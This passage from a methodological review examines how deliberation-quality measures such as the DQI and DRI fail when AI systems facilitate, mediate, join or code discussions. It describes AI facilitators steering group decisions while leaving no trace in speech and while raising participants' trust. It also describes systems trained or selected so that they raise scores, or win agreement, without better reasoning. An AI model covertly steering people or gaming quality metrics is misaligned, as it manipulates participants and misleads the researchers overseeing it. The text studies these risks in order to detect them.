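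This works well for reasons but less well for offers. When Omar says that most passengers should keep paying, he gives up part of what Kim wants, and Tom may make a concession in return. An AI that writes the same sentence gives up nothing, so if Tom makes a real concession in return, he gets nothing for it. Coders would still give both statements a 2 for constructive politics. Researchers who score AI participants should therefore report constructive politics separately from justification, or leave it out.

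### Facilitators without a score

The DQI leaves out a facilitator's neutral questions, but comparing facilitated and unfacilitated groups can still show whether people's replies improve. This works well for measuring a facilitator's overall effect, but it doesn't show which messages helped or whether the facilitator overlooked someone who needed an invitation to speak.

Researchers could test whether an AI facilitator's messages lead people to give reasons more often by having the software withhold some messages at random, as the Stanford platform did with its pop-ups. In the experiment by Parisi and colleagues, the principles-based facilitator diagnosed missing justification or premature consensus 636 times. If the software had withheld its message in a random half of those cases, coders could have compared how often people gave a reason in their next few messages. With 318 cases in each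 half, the study would have had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%. The chance would be lower if cases in the same group tended to have similar outcomes.

### Steering that leaves no trace in the speech

A speech score wouldn't have revealed the shift of 5.5 percentage points away from one charity in that experiment, because people can justify either split equally well and equally politely.

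A facilitator can even raise the score by steering the discussion. Suppose a facilitator asks whether everyone could accept free buses at weekends, and Kim writes, "I'd settle for free buses at weekends." A coder might give Kim a 2 for a compromise that the facilitator chose. Researchers can't rely on participants' opinions to reveal steering either, because Parisi and colleagues report that people trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators influenced the outcome.

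A defender of the DQI can fairly say that it measures discussion and was never meant to detect changes in outcomes. Researchers then have to compare decisions across many groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ, they need about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.842)² σ² / δ²

groups with the facilitator and the same number without, where σ is the standard deviation of the groups' decisions. If the share that groups give to a charity has a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a shift of 5.5 points takes about 117 groups of each kind. A city that holds one citizens' assembly can't run this test. The developer would have to run it beforehand, with many small groups discussing similar questions.

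### Systems that aim for the score

A quality score becomes less informative once a system is trained to raise it. Developers already train AI systems on measures of discussion quality, though for tasks quite unlike politics. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes a small AI judge that is rewarded in training for the quality of a panel discussion and penalised if the discussion turns a correct initial majority into a wrong verdict. The penalty is a sensible safeguard, but it requires a correct answer, which most political questions don't have.

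*Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) trains groups of agents with a reward that includes

*b* = 0.3Δ*q* + 0.2Δ*g* − 0.01,

where Δ*q* is the change in assessed quality and Δ*g* is the change in agreement. If agreement rises by 0.3 while quality falls by 0.15, *b* is still slightly positive, at 0.005. Other parts of the reward may outweigh this, but this part would pay the agents to agree on something worse.

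The same thing could happen with the DQI without any training. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a facilitator and keeps the one whose groups score highest. If differences in score come partly from real quality and partly from unrelated differences in style, and both follow bell curves, the expected improvement in quality is

gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(style)).

If style accounts for half the variation between versions, a version that scores 0.4 points above average is probably only about 0.2 points better. Training could widen this gap between score and quality, because a system may find ways to raise the score that none of the original versions used.

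People can also learn to write for a score. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) suggests that marking posts that meet deliberative standards motivates people to write better comments, and that the same kind of model could evaluate tools for improving discussion. AQuA gives questions a negative weight. If a platform used it for both purposes, participants might learn to ask fewer questions, and the evaluation would record that as an improvement.

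People who aim for a high score may well become better at deliberating, because they practise giving complete reasons and answering objections, just as students can learn a subject by preparing for a good exam. The danger that scores will rise without deliberation improving is greater for language models, which can already produce the kind of text that scores well. The simplest protection is to evaluate a system with a measure that wasn't used to develop it.

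The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) could measure how well an AI model reasons with others, but perhaps not for long. Flechtner suggests investigating whether developers could train models by rewarding coherence between considerations and preferences across several perspectives. The DRI measures something close to this, so if a model were trained this way, a higher DRI would no longer be independent evidence that it reasons better with others.

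The choice of target also builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises two related criticisms of the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández argues that a system's training data, targets and ways of combining opinions contain assumptions about the purpose of deliberation. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to form their own views through discussion. If endorsement is the target, a member's refusal to endorse a statement counts as a failure even when the member has a good reason for refusing.

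### Scoring only what people write

These problems are much smaller when the AI's words are not in the transcript, as in the randomised experiment by Li and colleagues, where the chatbot groups scored higher than the video groups. The chatbot's fluency can't raise the score directly there, so the DQI only needs to measure something worthwhile in human speech.

People who had talked to the chatbot scored higher at every level, from the weakest speakers to the strongest, whereas writing alone mainly raised the scores of those who already did well. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group also narrowed, by 0.56 points in chatbot groups and 0.37 in video groups. The researchers tested each of these changes separately but did not test the difference between them.

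There was also no clear sign that the chatbot steered people's opinions. The stronger evidence for this is that the direction of change didn't differ between conditions. On average, participants moved against facial recognition and work requirements by about a third of a point each, while views on public broadcasting hardly changed. Li and colleagues also point out that opinions moved by about the same total amount in every condition, but that is weak evidence, because the totals would also match if the chatbot had moved people half a point towards a policy and the video group had moved half a point away from it.

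This is the best case for using the DQI with AI. More human coding could settle the remaining doubt about the AI coder. A harder problem is that the chatbot may have weakened the link between what people write and how they reason. Indirect measures in medicine have a similar problem, since a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. The chatbot asked people how an opponent might reason, and the DQI rewards them for acknowledging an opponent's argument, so people may have become better at weighing objections or only at mentioning them.

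Writing alone didn't help, so a reminder to consider the other side can't be the whole explanation. But a conversation may just be better practice at mentioning objections. A DRI survey, or a hidden-profile task with a known answer, would help show whether the groups' reasoning had also improved.

The defence also covers only some uses of AI. It doesn't justify scoring an AI participant's speeches or an AI mediator's statement as evidence of deliberation. When an AI facilitates a live discussion, researchers can still compare the human messages, but they need a separate test of whether the AI steered the discussion. Because the defence depends on a comparison group, it can't show that any one assembly deliberated well. Li and colleagues add that everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, so it is unclear how much a group would gain if only one member had used the chatbot.

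### Three proposals for combining measures

Since no single score covers all of this, several researchers want evaluations to combine different kinds of evidence. The table compares three proposals.

| | Flechtner | Parisi and colleagues | Enríquez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people talk | Reasons, respect and engagement | Balance of participation, and whether the AI displaces human speech | The DQI |
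| How reasoning changes | Gain in DRI | Not included | The DRI, coherence of preferences, perspective-taking |
| Range of views | Distance between members' answers | Not included | Text measures of diversity |
| What people learn | Not included | Not included | Gains in knowledge |
| What the group decides | Not included | Agreement, and separately which options gain or lose | Consensus formation |
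| How participants feel | Not included | Preference and felt inclusion | Not a main measure |

Flechtner treats good discussion, a gain in the DRI and diverse starting views as necessary conditions for deliberation. Meeting all three is evidence of deliberation but not proof. These conditions rule out some misleading successes. For example, five copies of one model might agree more consistently after talking, but they would fail on diversity because their starting views barely differed.

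The test needs cut-offs, but none exist for deliberative quality, as Bächtiger and Lindell note. Requiring a gain in the DRI is also strict. Three of the 19 human forums would fail, and it would be odd to conclude that their members hadn't deliberated at all. A fairer test would compare the AI system with human groups that discussed the same questions, as Flechtner also recommends.

Flechtner applies the full test only to AI systems that act as "epistemic agents", meaning that people treat their contributions as reasoning with weight of its own. A tool only supports people's own reasoning. He suggests that when people start arguing with a system or trying to convince it, they are treating it as an agent. This is a useful warning for facilitators, because a group may start using a system as a tool and end up asking what it thinks they should do.

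Parisi and colleagues propose four separate targets: collective outcomes such as agreement, the distribution of decisions, the process of discussion, and participants' perceptions. Keeping them separate means that high satisfaction with a facilitator can't offset its steering of the group. They also note that developers often train and select language models using people's preferences. This could reward a facilitator that feels helpful without improving anything. A group could still do well on all four targets by quickly splitting the money evenly, without giving any reasons. Adding DQI scores for the human messages would show whether participants gave reasons.

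Enríquez and colleagues call for new benchmarks and list the widest range of possible components. One of these, gains in knowledge, is especially useful because the other two proposals don't check whether people leave with accurate beliefs. The benchmarks would also cover consensus formation, although the paper warns against premature consensus. An evaluation should count agreement as a success only if there is other evidence that people considered the alternatives. The proposal doesn't yet say how to weigh the components against each other, so it is not a finished test.

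For most human groups, the four separate targets are the best starting point, with measures of reasons and knowledge added. Flechtner's conditions are more suitable when AI systems deliberate among themselves or when people treat an AI as a member. In both cases, researchers should publish the separate results, not just a total.

### The norms that AI research favours

Research on AI and online discussion has concentrated on only some of these qualities. *AI and Deliberation* (Friess, Weinmann and Warné, 2025) reviewed 171 articles and recorded which deliberative norms each one addressed. Rationality appeared in 115 articles (67%), civility in 34, reciprocity in 15 and equality in 9. Another 27 didn't fit any of the four norms, and some articles counted towards more than one.

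Most work on rationality aimed to organise discussions or analyse single comments, for instance by finding arguments and mapping how they relate. Work on civility mainly involved detecting hate speech and other abuse. The few articles on equality included some on bots that encouraged people to participate.

Friess and colleagues suggest that reciprocity and equality are harder to automate because they often appear only over the course of a discussion, whereas software can find an insult in one comment. Equality also depends on who joins the discussion, which a tool used during the discussion can't change. Many of the articles came from computer science, had practical aims, and didn't draw on a theory of democracy.

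The researchers searched for articles in June and July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the review doesn't cover recent experiments with language models. Some of those measured equality by counting the turns each member took or the facts each contributed, so the balance of what studies measure may have improved. The older pattern is still a concern because language models imitate rationality and civility more easily than other qualities. An evaluation that measured only those two would test AI systems on the qualities where a high score is the weakest evidence of good deliberation. Friess and colleagues also cite the concern that such tools favour people with more formal education, who have had more practice at this style of argument.

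### Choosing measures for each role

No public body or deliberation platform appears to require any of these measures before it uses an AI system. Enríquez and colleagues recommend that platforms submit to independent evaluation and that governments require transparency about AI in civic platforms, but they don't name a body to check the quality of deliberation. Flechtner leaves standards for buying and using such systems to future work.

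He also warns that a measure that becomes a condition of approval can change what people think good deliberation is. Requiring a minimum DQI score would have this problem and would encourage developers to train for the score. It would be better to start by requiring the publication of several measures and a comparison of what groups decide with and without the system.

The table suggests where to start for each role.

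| Role of the AI | Suitable measures | What they would miss | Check that covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports individual speakers | DQI scores for human messages, compared with groups without the support | Better wording without better reasoning | A DRI survey, and a comparison group whose AI corrects only wording |
| Facilitates a live discussion | DQI scores for human messages, and each member's share of turns and new facts | Steering | A comparison of decisions across many groups with and without the facilitator |
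| Mediates by writing a shared statement | Members' endorsement, and DQI scores for their opinions and critiques | Agreement without shared reasoning, and minority reasons that the statement leaves out | A DRI survey before and after, and a question to each member about whether the statement includes their reasons |
| Participates in a human group | DQI scores for human messages, with the AI's justifications scored separately | Invented experiences and empty concessions | Fact-checking of the AI's claims, and a comparison with groups that have no AI member |
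| Deliberates only with other AI systems | DRI and diversity of views, compared with human groups on the same questions | Changes of position that don't depend on the other agents | Sealed monologues, and repeated surveys without discussion |
| Codes the transcript | Agreement with trained human coders in each category | A preference for AI-like wording | Human and AI scores for the same messages before and after an AI rewrites them |
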